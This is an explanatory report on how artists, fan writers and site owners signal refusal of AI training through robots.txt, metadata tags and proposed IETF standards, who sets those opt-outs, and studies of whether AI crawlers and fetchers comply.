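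The standard states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. The server will send a disallowed page to any program that requests it, but it withholds a password-protected page until the visitor logs in. Listing a path can also draw attention to it, because anyone can open robots.txt and see where the owner does not want visitors. According to Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all stated that their bots honor the file. Site owners depend on those promises, and later sections examine whether companies keep them.

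### A file for an illustrator's site

Suppose an illustrator wants to refuse AI training, stay in search results, and keep all crawlers out of a folder of client work. The file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

| Name | Group that applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Its own | Fetches no pages |
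| Googlebot | The asterisk group | Fetches everything outside /clients/ for Google Search |
| Google-Extended | Its own | Google does not use the site's pages for Gemini training, or to support answers in the Gemini app |
| An unlisted crawler, such as ClaudeBot | The asterisk group | Fetches everything outside /clients/, and its operator may train on it |

Google-Extended is a name used in robots.txt to control how Google uses the pages it crawls, not a separate crawler. When Google introduced it in 2023, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* (2023) explained that Google would keep crawling with Googlebot and its other bots, and would treat a rule for Google-Extended as an instruction about how it could use the copies. The rule now covers training of future Gemini models and grounding (looking up pages and basing an answer on them)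 in Gemini Apps and in Google's developer platform Vertex AI. It does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

The illustrator can therefore check only one of the two refusals. The server's log records each visit, so the illustrator can see whether GPTBot comes back and opens a page. Googlebot's visits look the same with or without the Google-Extended group, so the illustrator has to trust Google to keep pages copied for search out of AI training.

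Most of the file's gaps come from crawlers it doesn't name. The illustrator could add ClaudeBot and CCBot, but would have to keep adding names as new crawlers appeared, and could not add Midjourney's crawlers because the company does not disclose their names. The illustrator could instead disallow everything under the asterisk and write separate groups for the welcome crawlers. This would keep out every unlisted crawler that follows the standard, including those of web archives and small search engines. Googlebot's group would have to repeat the rule about /clients/, because Googlebot would no longer use the asterisk group.

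According to Fox (2026) in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave, the search engine Claude uses for web search. Fox adds that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt, so an owner who wants to stop them has to make the server refuse their requests.

### Signals on pages, sites and image files

DeviantArt devised two tags, noai and noimageai, around the time of the dispute over its image generator. The noai tag opts everything on a page out of AI use, and noimageai opts out only the images. A site can place the tags in a page's HTML, so it can make a different choice for each page. But a crawler has to download the page to find the tag, so the tag cannot prevent copying. It works only if whoever builds the dataset checks for it later.

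A site can also send the same words in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a file. This especially helps illustrators, because a program that downloads pictures from a list of links never opens the page where the artist posted them but does receive each picture's header. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a guide from IPTC, the organization that maintains the main metadata standards for news photos, describes the two tags as informal, though sites do use them.

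Two unrelated proposals go by the name ai.txt. Spawning, which runs a do-not-train registry, launched one in 2023. Its file lists types of media, such as images or audio, that developers may or may not use, and Spawning's software checks it when someone downloads the media for training. *ai-txt* (Cardillo, 2026), the other proposal, is an Internet-Draft, the IETF's name for a working document. It describes a file for policies that robots.txt cannot express, including license terms, separate rules for each AI agent, and requirements for attribution and disclosure. These additions would suit fan writers, whose main demand is often credit. But developers would have to write new software to read the file, and the draft expires on December 14, 2026 unless its author renews it.

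The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) came from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body. TDM stands for text and data mining, the EU legal term that covers much AI training. An owner sets a value to 1 to reserve these rights and can link to a policy with contact details and license terms, so developers know whom to ask for permission. The value can go in a file on the site, an HTTP header, a page's HTML or an e-book. The reservation's legal effect depends on EU copyright law, which a later section covers.

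Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects pages for a large number of websites, created Content Signals in 2025. An owner adds a line to robots.txt with separate answers for search, for AI training, and for use as input to an AI answer:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Leaving out the third answer, as this line does, neither permits nor refuses that use. The illustrator could thus refuse training by every company without naming any of them. This works only if a crawler's software recognizes the new line. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that Google's robots.txt software discards lines it does not recognize. Cloudflare proposed the signals to the IETF in a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), with a stated expiry date of April 4, 2026.

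Cloudflare's customers can easily confuse this kind of request with active blocking, which means refusing to send the page. Fox warns that choosing "Block" for AI training in Cloudflare's settings also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from reaching the site for search. Owners who want to refuse training but stay in search results have to choose "Disallow AI Training" instead.

When someone copies a picture, all of these signals stay with the site, but labels inside the image file go with the copy. The PLUS data mining field, described in IPTC's guide, uses one of a fixed set of values to show whether the rights holder permits data mining. Another label sits in a C2PA manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. This label can permit or refuse training, so software has to read its value rather than treat its presence as a refusal.

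A label in the file is the best of these formats for an illustrator whose work people repost, but many platforms remove it when a picture is uploaded, and a screenshot never contains it. A fan story pasted into a web form has no file to carry a label.

### The IETF's Content-Usage draft

With so many formats, a developer could miss a refusal. Krishnan (2026) reports that the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, held a workshop on the problem in September 2024. The IETF then set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group, which has adopted two drafts. One defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse, and the other explains how to attach those choices to a site.

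*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a Content-Usage line for robots.txt or an HTTP header. In robots.txt, the line gives a preference and, optionally, a path. Allow and Disallow still decide whether a crawler may fetch a page, while Content-Usage covers what its operator may do with the copy. An earlier version (IETF, 2025) calls this a "two-stage arrangement that distinguishes acquisition and usage." The illustrator could let any crawler open the gallery but refuse training on all of it.

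Agreeing on what the owner is refusing has been harder. A ban on "AI" would be too broad, because search engines have used AI at many stages of their work for years. The group therefore decided to describe purposes instead of technologies, as IETF's *AI pref update* explains. The other draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), covers the definitions. By November 2026, Cooper writes, the group had nearly settled its definition of AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It was still arguing over how to treat a chatbot that opens a page to answer a question. This matters to a comic artist or recipe writer who earns a living from site visits, because such an answer can replace a visit without any training.

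Some people think the IETF is already moving toward too many restrictions. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access because people need it to find, preserve and study online information. Fans have reason to agree, since many use the Wayback Machine to save stories that might disappear. A preference limited to training would not restrict this archiving, which is an advantage over blocking crawlers.

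### The shared training opt-out of October 30, 2026

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that they would honor one shared refusal of AI training. Kevin Kelley, who works on technical standards at Anthropic, had written the specification and sent it to the AIPREF group that day. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group and puts a special name, which Kelley calls a policy token, where the name of a crawler would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

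```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines refuse training on the whole site except the press kit. As usual, the longest matching rule decides. No crawler goes by this name, so software that does not recognize the token skips the group, as it would skip rules for another crawler. Crawlers need new software to read a Content-Signal or Content-Usage line, but many existing ones can already read a group like this. Cooper considers that the proposal's main advantage.

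Disallow under this token uses ordinary robots.txt syntax, but it refuses training without asking any crawler to stay away. If the illustrator added the group to the file above, ClaudeBot could still fetch the gallery under the asterisk group, and Anthropic would have to keep the pictures out of its training data. As with Google-Extended, the server's log would not show whether the company had done so.

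An asterisk group never counts as a training preference, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, so an owner who has disallowed everything for every crawler has still not refused training through this mechanism. The Allow line in the example states a preference in favor of training on the press kit, rather than just making an exception for it. An artist who wants to express no preference about a folder has no reason to list it under Allow.

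The companies gave different start dates, and according to Rijo, none had said by October 31 that it was reading the token.

| Company | Where it made the statement | When support starts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing Blog | February 1, 2027 |
| Google | Search Central blog and crawler documentation | "Early 2027" in the documentation |
| OpenAI | Post on its website | "In the coming months" |
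| Anthropic | Kelley's message to the IETF mailing list | No date, but Kelley wrote that the company "has already started implementing support" |

Google and Microsoft also differ on how the token affects AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that Google plans to treat a refusal under the token as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site's file names Google-Extended explicitly. Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so a site that refuses training this way also drops out of the pages that Gemini Apps can look up and link to. The owner can reverse this by allowing Google-Extended, but that also permits Gemini training. No setting lets an illustrator refuse Gemini training and still receive visitors from the Gemini app.

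Google-Extended does not affect the AI answers inside Google Search, and neither will the token. Google began testing a control for these answers in June 2026 in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, after the UK's competition regulator required one, according to PPC Land. An artist who objects to both training and AI answers in Search has to use a separate control for each.

Microsoft separates training from grounding more cleanly, giving site owners a setting for each (Schwartz 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Owners can allow grounding in Microsoft's own products while refusing it to the outside services that Microsoft supplies. None of these choices changes a site's ordinary Bing ranking. Microsoft is also ending its earlier method of limiting AI use, which relied on the NoArchive and NoCache directives. Owners who still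 use those directives will lose their restrictions unless they set the new preferences by March 1, 2027. An artist who opted out years ago and missed the change could therefore end up with no opt-out in force.

Site owners have a reason to keep their existing rules for individual crawlers. OpenAI and Google will both keep reading those rules, and a refusal that uses only the token has no effect at a company until that company supports the token.

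### A draft with powerful supporters

The token is not an IETF standard. Kelley submitted an individual draft, which anyone may do. People submit over 1,000 a year, according to Cooper. The AIPREF group has not adopted the draft, which will expire on May 3, 2027 if nobody updates it. Cooper thinks the formal status may matter little if the largest AI and search companies use the token and site owners add it to their files.

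*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition working on standards for publishers. Springer called companies' decision to back a draft together before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also reads the draft as treating training as permitted until an owner refuses. The draft's example supports part of this reading, because an owner who does nothing has expressed no preference, and companies already train on pages whose owners have said nothing.

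Cooper criticizes the companies for not letting owners state in one place that they allow search but not training. The AIPREF group already had a definition of search that the companies could have used, and Google and Microsoft together control almost the whole search market. Owners can still allow search and refuse training, since the token doesn't affect search rankings, but they have to work this out from each company's documentation.

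Compliance is voluntary, and Meta has not promised it, though a spokesperson said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, but he still considers it worth having as one more control. That seems right for an illustrator with a personal site, who can add two lines at no cost to refuse several large companies once they start to honor the token. The token does much less against hobbyists with scripts, like the people who scraped Cara.

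### What a rule about a location leaves out

Almost all of these signals apply to a location on the web, except for labels embedded in a picture or e-book file. In a position paper for the 2024 workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt incomplete because "many creators do not control websites where their content may appear." For example, a fan who posts on AO3 or Tumblr cannot edit the site's robots.txt. The site's operators control it, and a later section covers their choices.

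An illustrator with a personal site has more control, but only over that site. A robots.txt file covers a single host, so the one at example.com does not apply to pictures stored at images.example.com. It also does not apply to copies on other sites, such as a picture that a fan reposts on Pinterest or a book cover that a magazine reprints in a review. Those sites would have to refuse training as well, and many of their owners have no reason to. A rule for a folder can also cover too much, since it applies to everything in the folder, including a drawing by a guest artist who might be happy to see it in a training set.

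Developers can also get copies of a site's pages from someone else. When OpenAI introduced GPTBot, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches web crawling GPTBot, sparking blocking effort by website owners* noted that blocking it might not keep a site's content out of training data, since so many others scrape the web. The shared token improves on this in principle, because a preference about use could apply to a page however a company obtained it, while a rule for GPTBot covers only GPTBot's own visits. But companies would have to check the token for every page in the datasets they take from others, and the announcements do not commit them to doing so.

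A refusal does not change existing models, and it may not even cover pages that a company has collected but not yet used. Microsoft has said it will honor the new preferences as it crawls, so a page that Bing visited in January 2027 may have no preference on record until the crawler returns. A refusal can also disappear if an artist stops paying for a domain, because the robots.txt file goes offline with the rest of the site, while copies that others have already made remain.

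## Who sets the opt-outs, and who is left without one?

Most fan writers and many illustrators depend on a platform or hosting company to opt their work out of AI training. Researchers have counted how many sites opt out, and a few have tried to find out who made the decision.

### Large publishers refuse most

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly in 2023 and 2024, mostly on large sites. Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), examined the websites behind three AI training datasets. They found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample of sites from the same datasets.

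Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. They counted a site as refusing if its robots.txt named at least one AI crawler and barred it from the whole site. Refusals jumped in autumn 2023, soon after OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot. A year later, 12 to 14 percent of the largest sites refused, compared with 8 to 10 percent of the others. By then the rise had leveled off among the largest sites, and some had begun to remove their rules.

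More recent figures show that refusal rates vary widely by type of site. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Andrews, covers 11,100 popular pages and was written for Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools. In 2026, 12.7 percent of the sites named an AI crawler in order to refuse it, but among newspapers the share was 64 percent. Andrews reaches "four in 10" by adding another 27.2 percent that, by this count, close the site to every crawler with an asterisk rule. That figure looks too high, since Liu and colleagues found such rules on fewer than 2 percent of popular sites. It may include sites that close only some of their pages.

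Companies that want chatbots to mention them rarely opt out of AI training. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 18 of them, or 3.2 percent, blocked a training crawler. Of the 98 files that named GPTBot, only 11 blocked it. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but anyone can check counts like these against the public files.

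### Artists who want to refuse

Illustrators have as much reason as newspapers to refuse AI training, but few have technical staff. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, 87 percent of whom earned money from it. More than half expected AI art to have a significant or severe effect on their job security. Over 97 percent wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites.

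Of the artists surveyed, 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, about three quarters of this group said they would probably use it, although 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a company that ignores copyright would obey "a polite notice on a website".

Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it there, most often because they did not know how. Nine had no control over the file. Five pointed out that they also posted on platforms where they could not change anything.

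The researchers recruited participants through artists' professional networks, and 83 percent had already taken some action against AI. Most of those who had acted used Glaze, a program that disguises an artist's style, which two of the study's authors helped to create. The sample was therefore probably more worried about AI than artists in general, and perhaps better informed. If so, the share of all artists who have not heard of robots.txt may be higher than 59 percent.

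Liu and colleagues looked at 1,182 artists' websites listed by two US professional associations. Most of the artists used one of eight hosting companies, and the researchers opened accounts with each company to see what a customer could change.

| Host | What the artist could change in robots.txt | Artists' sites that refused AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | One switch, which refuses ten AI crawlers | 17% |
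| Wix (paid) | The whole file | None |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | Only whether search engines may crawl | None |
| ArtStation, Wix (free), Shopify | Nothing | None |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | All, because the host refuses for them |

Squarespace offered the easiest control, yet only 49 of its 293 artists had switched it on. In the survey, three quarters said they would probably refuse, but those were different people, and answering a survey takes less effort than finding a setting. Squarespace also explained the setting poorly. It promised that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only adds requests to robots.txt, and Squarespace did not list the crawlers it covered. Artists with paid Wix accounts could edit everything, but none had, and the researchers themselves found the editing page confusing.

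### Who wrote the refusals on 3.4 million sites

Lawenda, who works at a Polish computing center, extended the study of opt-outs from artists to national webs. In October 2026, Lawenda's crawler visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's recent crawls, and 3,445,751 responded. From each, it collected robots.txt, the home page's tags and headers, and the newer opt-out files. A site counted as opting out if it blocked a named AI crawler from the entire site, carried a signal such as Cloudflare's ai-train=no or the noai tag, or stated a refusal in plain language in one of these files.

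Opt-outs were rare, ranging from 0.70 percent of the German sites to 3.82 percent of the Czech ones. Almost all used robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which was designed for opt-outs, was the main method for at most 1.73 percent of them in any country. Lawenda separately checked a sample for refusals in terms of service and estimated that fewer than one site in a thousand had them.

To find out who wrote each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with templates that website platforms and hosting companies use. If a file matched a template that refuses AI training unless the owner changes it, Lawenda attributed the refusal to the company's default. Such defaults produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs, 71 percent of the Slovak ones and 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users, who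 may not know about it.

Defaults reach far more sites than settings that owners have to find and switch on:

| Company | How its opt-out works | Share of its sites that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
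| Squarespace's AI setting | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

The artists in Liu and colleagues' study switched on the Squarespace setting far more often than the site owners Lawenda measured. The samples come from different countries and years, but the gap suggests that artists are unusually motivated to opt out. Even so, most of the artists left the setting off.

One company's decision can change a whole country's opt-out rate. Shoptet's default allows search, refuses training and sets no rule for AI answers. Archived copies show that the line with these settings appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, apparently in a single update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 percent. Lawenda estimates that platforms account for 84 to 90 percent of the difference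 between these two countries and Germany. This is probably somewhat high, because Lawenda identified the platforms from the same robots.txt files that contain the opt-outs.

Lawenda did not ask shop owners whether they knew about the setting. An owner who saw it and agreed has the same file as one who never opened the page. The owner may be the wrong person to ask, since a freelance photographer may have taken the shop's pictures. The law is also unsettled on whether a default counts as the rightholder's refusal, as a later section explains.

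In Poland, Hungary and Germany, the largest group of opt-outs came from files that matched no template and no other site's file, but many of these also looked machine-generated. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as blank lines and the site's own name, only 0.23 to 0.44 percent of sites in any country had a unique refusal, so very few people seem to write their own.

Sites that refuse crawlers by name often miss some. Between 20 and 42 percent of them named only one company's crawlers. Only 18 percent in Hungary also refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with 53 percent in Poland. Common Crawl can still collect work from a site that refuses GPTBot but not CCBot, and many developers use its data. The shares refusing CCBot are probably too low, because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl.

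Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the most popular domains, were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3 percent opted out. Large sites may have staff who know how to opt out, or content that AI developers particularly want. Owners of small sites may also have decided that being found by chatbots matters more than opting out. Lawenda's data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

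### Why lists from Common Crawl miss refusals

Many studies of opt-outs take their list of websites from Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely appear in the archive. Refusal counts based on that list therefore miss many people who refused.

Lawenda measured the effect in Slovakia, whose domain registry publishes a complete list of names. In a random sample of 10,000 registered domains, 7,787 responded, and 4.30 percent of those opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of the sites on Common Crawl's list. That list had missed about a third of the opt-outs. Of the sampled sites missing from the list, 2.75 percent blocked CCBot, compared with only 0.35 percent of those on it. The two groups had similar rates of opt-outs that did not name CCBot.

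In the random sample, company defaults produced 30 percent of the opt-outs rather than 71 percent, and individual files produced 47 percent rather than 22 percent. The list omitted 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, because that file disallows CCBot. The range of 15 to 78 percent for defaults in the five countries is therefore probably too high. The size of the error is unknown outside Slovakia because the other four registries do not publish their lists.

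Lawenda's count also errs in the other direction, because it could not include active blocking, which leaves no record in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024 under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and at least 14 percent refused them. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. Some services that host artists' websites blocked crawlers too. Weebly refused ClaudeBot and ByteDance's Bytespider, while ArtStation and Carbonmade showed automated visitors a test like a CAPTCHA. An artist could therefore have some protection without knowing it, and without any recorded refusal that a dataset builder could read later.

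### When the platform refuses for its users

A default suits people who don't know the setting exists, including most of the artists surveyed. Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and CCBot in the robots.txt file for all its customers. Customers could not edit the file, so artists who wanted their pictures in training data could not let those crawlers in, and artists who also wanted to refuse ClaudeBot could not add it.

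Cloudflare's choices affect many more people, because it handles traffic for about a fifth of the web. In September 2024 it began to offer a one-click block on AI crawlers, and more than a million customers had chosen it by July 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). The company then announced that it would block AI crawlers "by default", but the policy described in the announcement is milder: Cloudflare asks the owner of each new domain whether to allow them. Unlike a preselected answer, asking has the advantage that the owner actually decides, but it does nothing for existing customers who never return to their settings.

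In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from September 15, it would by default block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertising on new domains. Lee and Becker explain the policy in *Your site, your rules*, reasoning that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare would also treat crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot, as training crawlers. Customers who had already blocked training would therefore also block Google Search unless they changed their settings first.

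Cloudflare softened its plan for dual-purpose crawlers, which collect pages for both search and AI training, before the plan took effect. Under the terms in Cloudflare's *Say it once*, such a crawler must respect a refusal of training in robots.txt to keep its access, and its operator must show publicly that refusing does not hurt a site's ordinary search results. On September 15 the company added the Disallow AI Training setting, which lets owners refuse training without leaving search. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* reports that Cloudflare moved existing sites onto this setting. Southern's (2026) *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that Google and Apple honored training refusals at that point, but Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt.

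It is hard to tell how many sites the change reached. Lawenda's crawl a month later found Cloudflare's managed robots.txt on at most 2.09 percent of the sites that use Cloudflare in any of the five countries. Either the new setting affected few sites there or it worked in ways the crawl could not detect, such as refusing requests inside Cloudflare's network.

Using advertising as the test also favors some makers over others. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that ad-funded domains now refuse AI training by default. That helps a recipe blogger who earns a living from ads, but an illustrator's portfolio or a volunteer-run fan archive usually has none. Makers who follow a norm against making money from their work are therefore the least likely to benefit.

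Other companies permit training by default. The website builder Springnest gives owners separate tick boxes for search, AI answers and AI training. Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content* explains that all three start ticked on both new and existing sites. An owner who has never heard of the page therefore has a setting that permits training, which is no better evidence of the owner's wishes than a refusal by Shoptet.

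Refusing by default also has drawbacks, because some writers want their work in training data. Lawenda points out that a few platforms' defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training models in those languages. Lawenda suggests that a platform can reduce the problem by telling owners that it has opted them out and how to opt back in. The default would still cover most of the same owners, though asking at sign-up gives better evidence of what each owner wants.

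### When the platform sells access

A platform that opts out on behalf of its users can also reverse that decision. Liu and colleagues found that 484 of the popular sites they followed removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker* and *Wired*; Dotdash Meredith, which owns *People* and Allrecipes; and Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

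Some sites removed their GPTBot rules without a known deal with OpenAI. More than ten sites owned by the publisher Future PLC did so in May 2024, and its chief executive said in August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. Liu and colleagues suspect private deals at a few smaller publishers but could not confirm them. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot to crawl them. Some were shops that may have hoped to gain customers, and others were popular right-wing misinformation sites that may have wanted to influence the models.

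A magazine normally owns the staff articles it licenses, but volunteers wrote Stack Overflow's answers, and Allrecipes built its collection from home cooks' recipes. When such a site removes the robots.txt line that blocks an AI crawler, it removes the opt-out for every contributor, including those who would have kept it. Contributors cannot restore the line because only the site can edit the file.

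In their statements, platforms tend to present themselves as the party that should agree and be paid. In Cloudflare's 2025 announcement, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that "any platform on the web should have a say" in who takes its content. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, wanted community platforms to be paid so that they could invest in their communities. Volunteers may well benefit from better software and moderation, but only if the company spends the money that way. In the same announcement, Dries Buytaert, who founded the publishing software Drupal, said that large sites can afford to detect crawlers and some can negotiate licenses, while most creators can do neither.

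Some deals also provide a kind of credit. Dotdash Meredith's contract requires OpenAI to link to its sites when ChatGPT shows relevant information from them. A link to a recipe page may lead readers to the cook who wrote it. This is closer to what fans mean by credit than a link to a dataset, but it helps the company first, since it earns the advertising money from the visit.

A platform can also train its own AI on its users' work. Robots.txt cannot prevent this, because the company already holds the files and does not need to crawl them. Liu and colleagues read the terms of the eight artists' hosts and found that only Adobe and ArtStation said they did not use or license customers' work for generative AI training. Wix's terms let it train its own AI tools on customers' content to maintain and improve its services.

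The protection creators get therefore depends largely on who owns the platform and what they want. AO3's operators come from fandom and have no investors to pay, so an opt-out they set is likely to match what most of its writers would choose. ArtStation's new owners recently made protection the default, and a later owner could reverse that.

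## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

A robots.txt opt-out, whether a platform or an illustrator wrote it, works only if the companies that run the crawlers obey it. Researchers can check this in a server's log, which records each request and the name the visiting program gave. In the tests so far, the large companies' training crawlers have mostly obeyed the file. Programs that open a page to answer a chatbot user's question often have not, and several of the companies that run them now say these programs don't have to.

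Training crawlers still make up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security reported by Fortune (2026), but their share is shrinking. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that visits on behalf of chatbot users increased more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025.

### Training crawlers

Liu and colleagues built two small websites with text, pictures and links. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk rule, while the other's disallowed each AI crawler by name. The team linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

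Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted, and seven obeyed its robots.txt: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot and Applebot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages at users' request, visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT about the site. The team confirmed that the visit came from OpenAI but could not explain it.

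This is fairly good news for an illustrator who refuses GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, but 12 of the 21 crawlers the team looked for, including PerplexityBot and Diffbot, never visited, so the experiment didn't test them. A company might also treat two obscure test sites differently from a large archive of stories. Both sites refused crawlers from the start, so the results don't show how quickly a crawler reacts to a new refusal. Liu and colleagues warn that some crawlers store a copy of robots.txt and may keep fetching pages for a while after the file changes.

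Another experiment, which Seiden and colleagues cite as evidence that scrapers follow some rules and not others, compared three versions of robots.txt. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, for example when the file closed certain pages to them. Bots that gather data for search engine optimization, which helps sites rank higher in search results, complied most. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI data scrapers and AI assistants fell in between, so weak compliance is not limited to AI companies.

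No one can tell from a server log whether a page later went into a model. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for evidence of this using articles from 91 English-language sites whose robots.txt refused all the crawlers in the study. They gave each model distinctive sentences from the articles, asked it to write the sentence that came next, and scored its answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored at least 0.83 on 112 of 1,796 sentences, Claude 3 Haiku on 95 and GPT-4o mini on 65.

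These matches suggest that the models had seen some of the text, but they are weak evidence that any crawler disobeyed. The sentences date from before May 10, 2023, and OpenAI published GPTBot's name only later that year. The team collected the robots.txt files in April 2024, so the companies may have copied the articles before the sites refused. The prompts for these models also listed words from the actual next sentence that the model had to use, which makes a close match easier. Cui and colleagues found no false matches when they checked, but they used a different procedure on a model whose training data is public. They also acknowledge that a developer could have obtained the text through a licensing deal or from another company that scrapes the web.

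### Fetchers that open a page for a user

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the two test sites. Both requested robots.txt first and then stayed out. The team also checked the 5,000 most popular third-party apps in ChatGPT's store and found 23 separate fetchers that other companies ran for these apps. Twenty never requested robots.txt, one usually did not, one requested it incorrectly because of a bug, and one obeyed it. A user could therefore often use an app from OpenAI's own store to open a page that ChatGPT itself would not.

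ChatGPT's own fetcher obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test but not in a later one. On March 28, 2025, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in a folder that their robots.txt closed to ChatGPT-User. The fetcher requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. Liu and colleagues had closed a whole site and Cui and colleagues only one folder, so either OpenAI had changed the fetcher between the tests or the fetcher handled the two rules differently.

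Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT about prices and rankings on five commercial sites that disallowed its fetcher, including Amazon and Rotten Tomatoes. ChatGPT answered 36 to 60 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the site. The team treats this as proof that the fetcher opened the pages, but that conclusion is less secure than the one from the server log, because ChatGPT could have found the same information in search results or on another site.

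At the time of these tests, OpenAI's documentation still promised that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. OpenAI removed the promise on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Chen and colleagues ran the newest measurements from September 15 to November 10, 2026. They created pages that each contained a secret code, gave each company's service a different address for each page, and asked questions that could be answered only by reading the page. Because nobody else had that address, they could tell which company had sent a request even if the fetcher gave a false name.

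| Company | Does its fetcher ask for robots.txt? | Network addresses it came from | Name it gives | Typical number of requests for one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No | 7,774 | An ordinary browser on a Mac | 6 |
| OpenAI | No | 235 | ChatGPT-User | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 47 | Claude-User | 1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, because those companies' fetchers never requested the file. They did not catch a fetcher breaking a rule, since their own sites allowed every crawler. The evidence about Anthropic is less complete. Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests, and Anthropic promises that it obeys the file, but Chen and colleagues could not test that promise on sites that blocked nothing. The fetcher that Cui and colleagues tested also read the file.

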